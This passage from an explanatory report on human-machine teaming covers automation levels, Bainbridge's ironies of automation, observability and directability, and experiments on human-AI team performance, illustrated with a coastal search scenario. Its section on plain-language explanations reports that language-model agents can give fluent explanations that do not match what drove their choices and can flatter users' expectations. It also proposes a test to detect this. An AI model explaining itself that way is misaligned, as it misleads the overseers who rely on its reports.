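The levels are partly independent. In fog the coordinator might stop trusting the picture ranking and look at every frame herself, without changing how the boats get their orders. But a fault in one function can still affect the next. If an aircraft discards the only frame that shows a survivor, she won't know to send a boat there, even though she is free to choose which boat to send.

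Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They judged a design first by how it affects the person's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and by whether it leads to complacency or loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action came second. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who looks only at the machine's performance misses part of the result.

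An experiment with a simulated weapon task gives some support to dividing work by function. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a condition in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to pilots because of this performance, independent of any moral argument. However, a faster response on a monitoring task is a narrow benefit, and it doesn't show that pilots make good release decisions.

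### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) followed the same reasoning from the operator's side. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied process industries, where operators monitor chemical plants and similar machinery. In her account, designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate whatever they can and leave him the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody designed as a job. These include the hardest cases, because the simpler ones were easier to automate. He also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

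An operator who takes over from a machine needs skills that the machine has stopped him from practising. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of watching, the expert may control the plant like a beginner. He then finds it hard to tell whether the readings are swinging because of the fault or because of his own clumsy corrections. Something is already wrong with the plant by the time he is called, so he needs more skill than usual.

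The operator who takes over also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must take over in seconds has to act on very little information. In the search, a coordinator who has let the program run for three hours would not know that it had sent an aircraft back to the northern corner twice, or why.

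Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, he has no good way of checking those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

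Bainbridge feared that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of their first operators, who had learned by running the plants manually, and that later recruits would never acquire those skills. A plant can therefore look safe for years while the operators it depends on retire. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get to practise on the real system.

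Fitts and his co-authors anticipated much of this. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 report advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It also predicted that pilots who relied on an autopilot would lose some of their skill in flying by hand, a loss that Mindell partly blamed for the crash of Air France 447. Fitts's group wanted people to have active work to keep them alert, but later engineers mostly remembered the report's list rather than this advice.

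Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the process can drift safely for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and act. A failure that develops in seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She also recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should be designed to fail obviously, because they can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. For example, if a search aircraft keeps correcting for a failing motor, an early warning would help its handler more than a straight track.

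### Measuring the trade-off

Bainbridge argued mostly from cases and earlier laboratory work. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the central claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it automated one of the four functions to a higher level, or if it automated a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

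The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers couldn't average the results directly. Instead, they ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the outcomes as well, and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two orders agreed. Tau is 1 when the orders match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Average tau as automation increased |
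|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 0.51 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance when the person had to take over after a failure | −0.34 |

More automation was associated with better results while everything worked, and with worse results when the person had to take over. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Workload tended to fall with more automation, but not by a statistically significant amount. Performance after a takeover seemed most likely to suffer once automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the search, a program that ranks pictures would therefore carry less of this risk than one that decides where the boats go.

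Because the method uses only ranks, it shows the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, which a service needs to know to decide whether automation is worth having. If a program saves ten minutes in every search that goes well and loses three hours in every search where it fails, it saves time on average only if it fails in fewer than about one in 19 searches. The lumberjack effect complicates this calculation, because a more automated program may also lose more time in each failure. Average time is also a poor measure when a survivor can last only two hours in the water, because a three-hour delay could be fatal.

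Jamieson and Skraaning, who test automation in realistic control-room simulators, criticize this evidence in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* because only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. The results of those four were inconsistent. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse performance among military personnel planning routes for uncrewed aircraft, and no difference in the other two studies. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, automating more of the procedures left performance and workload unchanged and improved the operators' awareness of the situation. They conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work.

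This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory result directly to a control room, but it is weaker evidence that the trade-off disappears there. Of the five experiments in their comparison, only the one with air traffic controllers reports how people performed after having to take over, and it found no effect. The ranking method also counts any statistically insignificant difference as zero, so a small experiment can easily produce a zero by failing to detect a real effect. These studies still mostly don't test whether experts escape the ironies.

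Research on newer systems has not settled the question. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis of cars that do part of the driving, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload and many more glances away from the road, while others found workload much like that of ordinary driving. According to the Straits Times column, almost 30 per cent of people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Bainbridge described this kind of failure, though the column gives no comparison with people driving unaided. The column also reports an eight-month study of generative AI at a US technology company, where higher productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. If that pattern is general, then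 unlike older automation, AI that produces work for people to review could add to their workload instead of reducing it.

### The work that substitution creates

Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected function allocation altogether in 2002. According to de Winter and Dodou, they argued that the method depends on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the system. They said people and computers don't have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can match in advance. Using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people around it, often unexpected ones. Dekker and Woods wanted developers to ask how people and automation can coordinate their work, rather than who does what.

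Replacing a lookout on one of the search boats with an aircraft creates new work. The aircraft sees farther, so on Fitts's terms the exchange is an improvement. But the lookout used to shout when he saw something, noticed that the skipper was tired, and knew without being told that the plan had changed. Now somebody has to check the aircraft's pictures, send it the new plan, monitor its battery and keep it clear of the rescue helicopter. The designers did not include these tasks when they divided up the functions, because the tasks did not exist before the exchange. If nobody is assigned to them, they usually fall to the coordinator, who is already the busiest person in the search.

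De Winter and Dodou reply that the objection misreads Fitts, because half of the list concerns abilities, such as judgment and improvisation, that he thought no machine could replace. They also complain that theories of coordination are hard to test and don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. Their second reply is stronger, because somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft or the boat crew will watch the eastern bay, and "coordinate well" doesn't answer that. But Dekker and Woods are right that the answer is incomplete until it includes the time and effort the new work takes. A service could meet both demands by dividing the tasks, running an exercise, recording everything people had to do that wasn't in the plan, and dividing the tasks again.

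### The dispute over levels

Critics have made similar objections to levels of automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, groups Dekker and Woods with the US Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the Pentagon, and Bradshaw and colleagues (2013). Between them, these critics argue that the levels have no scientific basis and little use, encourage designers to fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable.

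Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who had developed their own scale of levels of automation, answered critics of such levels in 2018. They argued that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function. Levels also let researchers vary automation systematically and measure its effect on workload, awareness and performance. A level can change during the work, so using levels doesn't require a fixed division of tasks. They also argued that anyone who builds an automated system has to decide how much it will do, whether or not they call the result a level.

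The last point is hard to dispute, but it supports making the decision more than it supports using any particular scale. Some practitioners have found the scales unhelpful. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that began with rigidly defined levels for their pilots. Several abandoned them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Car makers and their regulators, however, have adopted a scale of six levels for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning note that it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both affect how the car moves.

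Kaber concedes that individual experiments give inconsistent results, but he wants more detailed models and would keep the levels of automation until there is something to replace them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also thinks refining the model can address some of the doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning regard this as a poor reason for keeping a theory that has predicted so little in complex work.

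The two sides may disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. In *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023) compared levels of automation with two more flexible approaches for a fighter aircraft accompanied by drones. They suggest that levels work best when the situation is simple and changes slowly, because planners can then foresee who should do what. As threats multiply and change, planners must specify the division of work in ever more detail, and approaches that rely on continual feedback become more attractive. This fits what the airlines found, but the study rests on theory and workshops with military officers, and the researchers call it preliminary.

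In command, levels are most useful for recording a decision. "Level five for sending boats, level seven for moving aircraft" is a clear order if both parties use the same scale. The levels don't predict how well the coordinator will cope when the program fails.

### Who sets the level

Even a clear order like that leaves out who may change the level once the search has begun. The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptable automation, where the operator sets the level, from adaptive automation, where the system does. An adaptive system may switch at fixed times, after a critical event, or when measurements suggest that the operator is struggling. US Air Force fighters carry an adaptive system that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee credits it with saving several lives but warns that it may make pilots complacent.

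An operator who makes the change herself knows it is coming and can prepare for it. Studies comparing the two arrangements have generally favoured operator control for workload, performance and preference, though the committee notes that there are few of them. However, operators may be unable to change the level when they most need to, for example because a pilot has lost consciousness or a coordinator is too busy with three simultaneous sightings.

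The power to change the level is a form of authority, even when it looks like a screen setting. If the coordinator moves the program from level five to level six at dusk, she has decided that boats may leave without her approval. If nobody tells the coordinator who relieves her, he may wait for an approval request that the program will never send. If the program changed the level itself because its sensors registered her slow responses, whoever approved the switching rule made that decision, perhaps months earlier.

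Under the Australian principle that delegating a task doesn't remove accountability for it, that person should answer for the rule, and the coordinator should answer for how she used any power she had to override it. The service can establish this afterwards only if it has recorded the level for each function, who or what could change it, and who approved the arrangement, because the level alone doesn't identify the people involved.

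## What a machine must do to work in a team

To work in a team, a machine must do more than perform its own task well. A search aircraft may fly its pattern without fault and correctly turn for home when its battery runs low, but if it sends no report, the coordinator will go on believing that something is searching the eastern area. Dividing the tasks well doesn't prevent this, because the failure is in the coordination between tasks. Researchers have spent more than twenty years turning the demands of joint work into something engineers can build and test.

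### The Basic Compact

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people work together. It gives four requirements for joint activity: the participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, which is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages.

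They call the agreement the Basic Compact, and it is often tacit. Each party agrees to sometimes put off its own short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, to correct misunderstandings when it notices them, and to give notice before it drops out. Drivers on a busy road have this kind of agreement even though they are going to different places. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn the others that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

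The compact needs constant upkeep. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to check. He was doing an aide's job because the display didn't show him who had seen the event.

Common ground also fails when each side waits for the other to ask. In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, Stefik (2023) retells the story of a technician who spent several phone calls trying to work out why sticky black fluid was dripping into a customer's wood stove. When he visited, he found a fishing weight on the damper that lets in air. The customer had hung it there to stop a clinking noise, and hadn't mentioned it because nobody had asked. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the US research organisation MITRE,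 says teammates should offer information and help without being asked.

Klein and colleagues thought that no machine that existed then or was expected soon could enter fully into such a compact. They imagined that some might eventually manage a reduced form of it, as a young child or a novice does. Even an aircraft that does no more than report "leaving in four minutes, eastern area two-thirds searched" before it turns for home fulfills the part of the compact that the coordinator most needs.

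### The ten challenges

Two of the ten challenges concern commitment to the joint work. A machine must take part in the compact, including the work of maintaining common ground, and it must help limit the effort that coordination takes. These requirements are in tension because every report takes somebody's time. If six aircraft each send a status message every 30 seconds, the coordinator gets a message every five seconds and can do little but read.

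Five more requirements concern mutual understanding. A machine must have an adequate model of what the others intend and are doing, be predictable, make its own status and intentions obvious, interpret the signals of others, and help to direct attention to what matters. This proved hard in airliners, where pilots using the most automated flight management systems sometimes wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also hide trouble, as Bainbridge had warned, for example by silently correcting for ice on the wings. Engineers usually respond by adding an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to sound either too early and too often, or too late. They also say that the more a machine adapts to its users, the harder those users may find it to predict.

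The last three concern changing course. People must be able to direct the machine, the machine must be able to negotiate goals, and its planning software must treat every plan as provisional. Traditional planning software took in a set of goals and produced a plan as if nothing would change. To make machines directable, Klein and colleagues favoured "policies", limits that people can set and alter while a machine is running, without changing its code or depending on its cooperation.

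### Three properties and how to test them

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already called for designers to ensure from the beginning that users can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it smoothly. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses three properties, observability, predictability and directability, and relates eight of the ten challenges to them. Each property applies to the people as well as the machine.

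A party is observable if the others can see and interpret what matters about its status and its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. To test this, an engineer can pause an exercise without warning and ask the coordinator where the third aircraft is, what it is doing, how much longer it can fly and whether it is in trouble, then compare her answers with the aircraft's log. The engineer can also tape over a camera and time how long somebody takes to notice.

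A party is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. To test this, the engineer can show a handler twenty recorded situations, stop each recording just before the aircraft acts, and have the handler write down what it will do next. If the aircraft flies straight on in sixteen of them, a handler who always writes "straight on" will score 80 per cent without understanding the aircraft, so the engineer needs to look at the other four. The engineer has to repeat the test after every software update.

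A party is directable if others can change what it does, by an order or something milder, such as a warning. The engineer can test this by sending an aircraft a new order while it is searching, while it is avoiding a squall and while it is on its way to recharge, and timing each response. How quickly it must respond depends on the task. At 15 metres a second, an aircraft that takes 20 seconds to respond flies another 300 metres first. That hardly matters if the order is to search a different bay, but it could be disastrous if a rescue helicopter is approaching. The engineer should also check that the aircraft ignores an order from someone who has no authority to give it.

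Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for enough of each property, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Interdependence analysis

How much a machine must do to work in a team depends on who relies on whom, and for what. Johnson and colleagues determine this through interdependence analysis, the central step in their coactive design method. They define capacity as everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time and battery charge. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies. It is hard when the work can't be done without the other party, and soft when the other party's help only improves the work, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson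 and colleagues have observed that skill with soft interdependence often distinguishes great teams from good ones.

Dealing with one dependency can create another. A blind person who takes a guide dog to help find the way now has to control where the dog goes.

In the analysis, the designer first splits the job into tasks and lists the capacities each task needs. The designer then names a performer and one or more possible supporters for each task, and rates them by colour. A green performer can do the task alone, a yellow one can do it but isn't fully reliable, an orange one has only some of the capacity needed, and a red one has none. For a supporter, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the work more reliable, orange means the performer can't do the task without its help, and red means it can't help. Finally, the designer repeats the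 ratings with other performers to find the different ways the team could do the task.

Three rows for the coastal search might look like this:

| Task | Capacities needed | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a shape in the water is a person | A clear picture, and judgment about doubtful shapes | Aircraft: yellow, because it sometimes confuses seals with swimmers | Coordinator: yellow, because she can correct its mistakes |
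| Bring a boat to a drifting survivor | Boat handling, and the survivor's current position | Boat crew: orange, because they can't see a head beyond the swell | Aircraft: orange, because the crew needs its view from above |
| Go on searching while the radio link is down | Navigation, battery charge, and the positions of other craft | Aircraft: yellow, because its data on other craft go out of date | Coordinator: red, because she can neither see nor reach it |

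For the shape in the water, the coordinator must see the picture with its time and position. She must be able to rely on the aircraft to send her every doubtful shape and to circle until she replies or a set time runs out. Her reply must also change what the aircraft does, so a screen that only lets her label the picture isn't enough. Johnson and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Terrence Fong built in 2001 for a robot that couldn't always determine whether an obstacle was passable. A handheld computer showed the operator a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, the robot's software decided. A rescue service would need a more cautious default, such as marking the position for a second look, because a coordinator who doesn't reply may just be busy.

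The drifting survivor is a case of hard interdependence. The skipper must be able to see the survivor's position, updated as the survivor drifts, and how much longer the aircraft can stay. He must be able to rely on the aircraft to remain overhead until the boat arrives, or to warn him before it leaves. He must also be able to move it if it gets in the crew's way, which gives him authority that the search plan may have reserved for the coordinator.

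When the radio link drops, nobody can direct the aircraft until contact returns, so the coordinator must set beforehand how long it may continue alone, at what height and within what boundary. She must be able to predict that it will finish its current track and, after ten minutes of silence, fly to a named point at a height that no other craft uses. Meanwhile, her screen should mark its last known position as old. Once contact returns, the aircraft should send a log of where it flew and what it photographed, so that she knows which water still needs searching. The service could instead send up a second aircraft to relay the signal. This would change the coordinator's rating from red to yellow, but it would leave one fewer aircraft for the search and make the link depend on the relay staying in position.

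Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. Signals took at least half a second to get through, so the operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance. The team therefore put a lot of effort into making the walking software reliable by itself.

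For the hose, the team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't verify its grasp and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then showed the operator each step in advance, and finally let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs of the competition, the robot used 50 of these recorded sequences, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

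The team won with 52 out of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up, although both teams' robots fell 12 times. This fits the claim that designing for interdependence helps a team recover from trouble. But a single competition can't separate the merits of the method from the skill of the team, which included some of the method's inventors. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, while the other one per cent required control of individual joints. A designer who kept only frequently used controls would have removed joint control, but the team reports that it would have failed three of the five runs without it.

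### Shared mental models and situation awareness

Members of a team can have all the right information and still understand it differently. Psychologists say people have a shared mental model when they hold similar ideas about the task, the equipment and one another's roles. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening at the moment. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review by Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), uses her definition of shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness of whatever they all need to know. By this definition, the skipper needn't know how cloudy it is over the northern corner, but he and the coordinator must both know which boat is going to the survivor.

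To measure situation awareness, researchers often freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask each participant what is happening and what will happen next. They score the answers against the simulator's record. For a team, they can also compare members' answers with each other, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose the coordinator and the skipper both need to know ten facts and each gets seven right. They might have all seven in common, or as few as four. If both gave the same wrong answer about which area a boat had finished, the shared mistake would raise their score on a measure of agreement alone.

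Mental models change more slowly, so researchers can measure them before or after the task. They may ask each member to rate how closely pairs of ideas are related, such as low battery and gaps in the search, and then compare the members' ratings. For an aircraft, an engineer can instead read out its stored map, plan and list of roles and compare them with what the people believe.

Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, point out that projection in human-robot teams must include changes of authority. A coordinator of six aircraft may know where each will be in ten minutes and still be unprepared when one hands control back to her. All five experts they interviewed thought it essential that machines monitor the people they work with, but considered a person's understanding or intention much harder to measure than physical performance.

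### Explanations in ordinary language

In 2004 few machines could interpret their operators' signals with real understanding, and Stefik judged in 2023 that AI still fell short of the ten challenges. Agents built on large language models, AI models trained to produce text, have made some of the challenges easier. Lou and colleagues describe agents that explain themselves, sustain long exchanges and revise their own work. Ordinary language also helps people direct a machine and negotiate its goals. For example, a coordinator can type "leave the north for now, the skipper doesn't believe that wreckage report" and get back a new plan with reasons. With an older program, she might have had to work out which settings expressed her doubt.

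A language model helps less with observability, and may even give a false impression of it. A conventional program that sends boats to the area with the highest score can display the scores. A language model explains a choice by generating more text, which is not guaranteed to describe what produced the choice. Lou and colleagues warn that agents can mislead people by stating things that are untrue and by accommodating their expectations too readily, which creates false confidence. They don't measure how often an agent's explanation differs from the real cause of its action.

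A rescue service can test whether its agent's explanations include what determined its choices. Suppose the agent sends a boat to the northern area and gives the current as its reason. An engineer runs the case again with the same current, but moves the northern area from the top of the list to the bottom. If the agent now chooses whichever area comes first, and still gives the current as its reason, the explanation has left out the effect of the list order. Because a language model can give different answers to identical questions, the engineer has to run both versions many times before drawing a conclusion.

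The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected don't fully deal with this problem. One of them, from a NASA standard, says decision aids must provide explanations, rationales and the consequences of possible actions. An agent could meet this requirement as worded with explanations that were fluent but false. Another says an aid must notify its user when a problem is beyond its capability, which would be especially valuable in an agent that always gives an answer. However, only three of the 361 requirements in their first collection concerned the limits of decision aids, and none of the 448 in their second did.

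Policies like those Klein and colleagues proposed offer some protection because they don't depend on the agent's account of itself. If separate software passes the agent's orders to the boats and blocks any that would take them too far offshore, the limit holds no matter how persuasive the agent's reasons are.

### Authority fixed in advance and authority that shifts

A limit on distance may stay the same all night, while control of an aircraft passes back and forth several times an hour. Mavridou and colleagues make a similar distinction in their taxonomy, published in July 2026. They sorted the 361 requirements, which came from standards, regulations and research papers, into six categories and 21 subcategories. One category, team capabilities and authority, covers the limits that designers build into the system. Another, control and coordination, covers how people and machines divide authority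 while they work. In the coastal search, the distinction might look like this:

| Matter | Fixed in advance | Can shift during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Flight settings | The range of heights and speeds that is safe for the aircraft | The height the coordinator chooses within that range |
| Control of an aircraft | A person's power to override it or shut it down | Whether the handler or the software is steering |
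| Restart after an emergency stop | The rule that a person must authorise it | When the handler authorises it, if at all |
| Loss of contact | The safe state that the aircraft must enter | Which boat or aircraft takes over its area |

The categories don't separate the two kinds perfectly. For example, Mavridou and colleagues describe a person's power to override a machine as a structural limit, but list the specific requirements for override and shut-down under safety.

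When something fails, authority may have to shift quickly between the machine and a person. In their analysis, the machine leads in detecting the failure and making itself safe, a person usually leads in choosing the response, and both help to carry it out. If a motor overheats, the aircraft slows down, turns away from the boats and reports which motor is failing and how long the aircraft can stay in the air. The handler needs these details to choose a response. The handler decides to recall the aircraft, which flies home while a boat takes over its area.

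If the handler can't be reached, the machine has to protect itself and others without an order. Once a system passes its safety threshold, the NASA standard requires it to take protective action, such as an avoidance manoeuvre or a stop, or to request that the operator take over. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but an aircraft over the sea can't, so the service has to define a safe state for it, such as circling at an assigned height until its battery reaches a set level and then flying home.

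The experts objected to the assumption that control always runs from the person to the machine. They said the machine may have to guide a person or temporarily take precedence during an error or under time pressure. The fighter jet system for avoiding ground collisions takes precedence in this way, but only under a rule people approved beforehand.

Mavridou and colleagues tested the taxonomy on the second collection, 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six fields, and 412 fitted an existing subcategory. Only one requirement concerned recovery from failure, three concerned starting or restarting a system, and four concerned override or shut-down. The researchers regard this scarcity as a real gap in how people specify human-robot teams. But the first collection contained 11 requirements on recovery and 11 on override. It drew on formal standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration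 and the standards body ISO, whereas nearly half the sources for the second were papers from a single conference. The gap may therefore be smaller in formal standards than in research papers.

The second collection had 61 requirements for emergency and first response. Seven were about putting or keeping a machine in a safe state, but none were about overriding it, restarting it or recovering from its failure. A rescue service that relied on those sources would have to write its own rules for who may send an aircraft back to work after the radio link returns.

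## How human-machine teams perform in experiments

Even if a machine meets all these requirements, the team may perform no better than a person or a machine working alone. Researchers compare the team either with the person alone or with whichever of the two, person or machine, does better alone. On average, teams perform better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two.

### The two comparisons

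Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call a win in the first comparison human augmentation and a win in the second human–AI synergy. A team can have one without the other, as an invented example shows. The coordinator and the planning program each examine the same 100 pictures from the search aircraft and decide whether each one shows a person.

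| Who is right | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the program | 25 |
| Only the coordinator | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

Alone, the coordinator gets 70 pictures right and the program gets 85. When she sees the program's answers and makes the final decision, only the 35 pictures on which they disagree can change the result. She accepts the program's answer in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 5 of the 10 where she is right. With the 60 pictures that both get right, the team scores 60 + 15 + 5 = 80, ten more than she does alone and five fewer than the program does.

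In this example, she needs very little judgment for the team to beat her own score. Settling all 35 disagreements by tossing a coin would be enough, since she would get 17 or 18 of them right. For the team to beat the program, she has to settle more than 25 correctly, or about 71 per cent. If she settled all 35 correctly, the team would score 95.

The comparison a commander needs depends on the choice being made. If law or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the first comparison shows whether the program is worth giving to the coordinator. The second shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping her in charge, which is five pictures in every hundred in this example.

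### What the average experiment found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The AI was mostly the older kind that classifies or predicts, rather than generative AI, which produces text or pictures. In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 preprint, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A g of 0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group.

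| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The 2026 result shows that the loss was not just a defect of older AI. The loss was larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap too widely to show that teams are getting worse. The 2026 figures also call for some caution. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work themselves. Few of the 420 papers measured the AI alone. When the researchers left out the most unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably covers few experiments with the newest models.

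The second comparison is also slightly biased against the team. Researchers pick the better single performer after seeing the scores, so they are more likely to pick one who was lucky that day.

The averages hide big differences between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, the average effect of teaming was negative in decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), and positive in creative tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The creative gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines an idea, which people may be better at, with a lot of routine detail, which AI handles at least as well. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person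 then chose between their answers. Only three of the experiments gave each side separate parts of the job from the start, too few to show whether that works better. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the researchers present this as a lead for future experiments, not a proven cause.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the type of task. Teams outperformed both when people were better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The effect of task type may partly reflect this difference in ability, since the 2026 analysis found that AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks. If the pattern holds, teams will find it harder to outperform the AI alone as machines improve, unless people change how they work with them.

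### Knowing when to defer

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depends on whether that person can tell when the AI is right. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same screens, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. This is probably because people who know birds can also tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one are less able to judge the AI's answers.

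Professional skill doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the radiology experiment that Autor and Manyika cited against partial automation. In it, 227 radiologists diagnosed cases drawn from 324 patient records at Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the chest X-ray, and in some experimental conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history, the predictions of CheXpert, or both. CheXpert is an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each of several diseases but doesn't converse or explain its predictions. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

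CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their estimates towards those predictions. Their diagnoses improved when its predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did help, although some of that benefit may come from the way the researchers measured accuracy, because the five experts whose judgments served as the standard had also seen the history.

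To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They described each radiologist's final estimate with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of CheXpert's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what CheXpert adds to the evidence already seen. The radiologists gave CheXpert too little weight relative to their own reading, so b was smaller than d. They also treated its assessment as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises the radiologist's estimate to three to one, or 75 per cent. CheXpert also gives three to one, based on the same shadow. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, the combined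 odds would be nine to one, or 90 per cent. Because they rest on the same shadow, the right answer is still close to 75 per cent.

Giving CheXpert too little weight would, by itself, only have reduced its benefit, but counting shared evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without CheXpert. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated who should handle each case, weighing errors against the cost of a radiologist's time. They assigned most cases to a radiologist alone or to CheXpert alone, and few to a radiologist who could see CheXpert's predictions. They would have assigned many more cases to the two together if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly.

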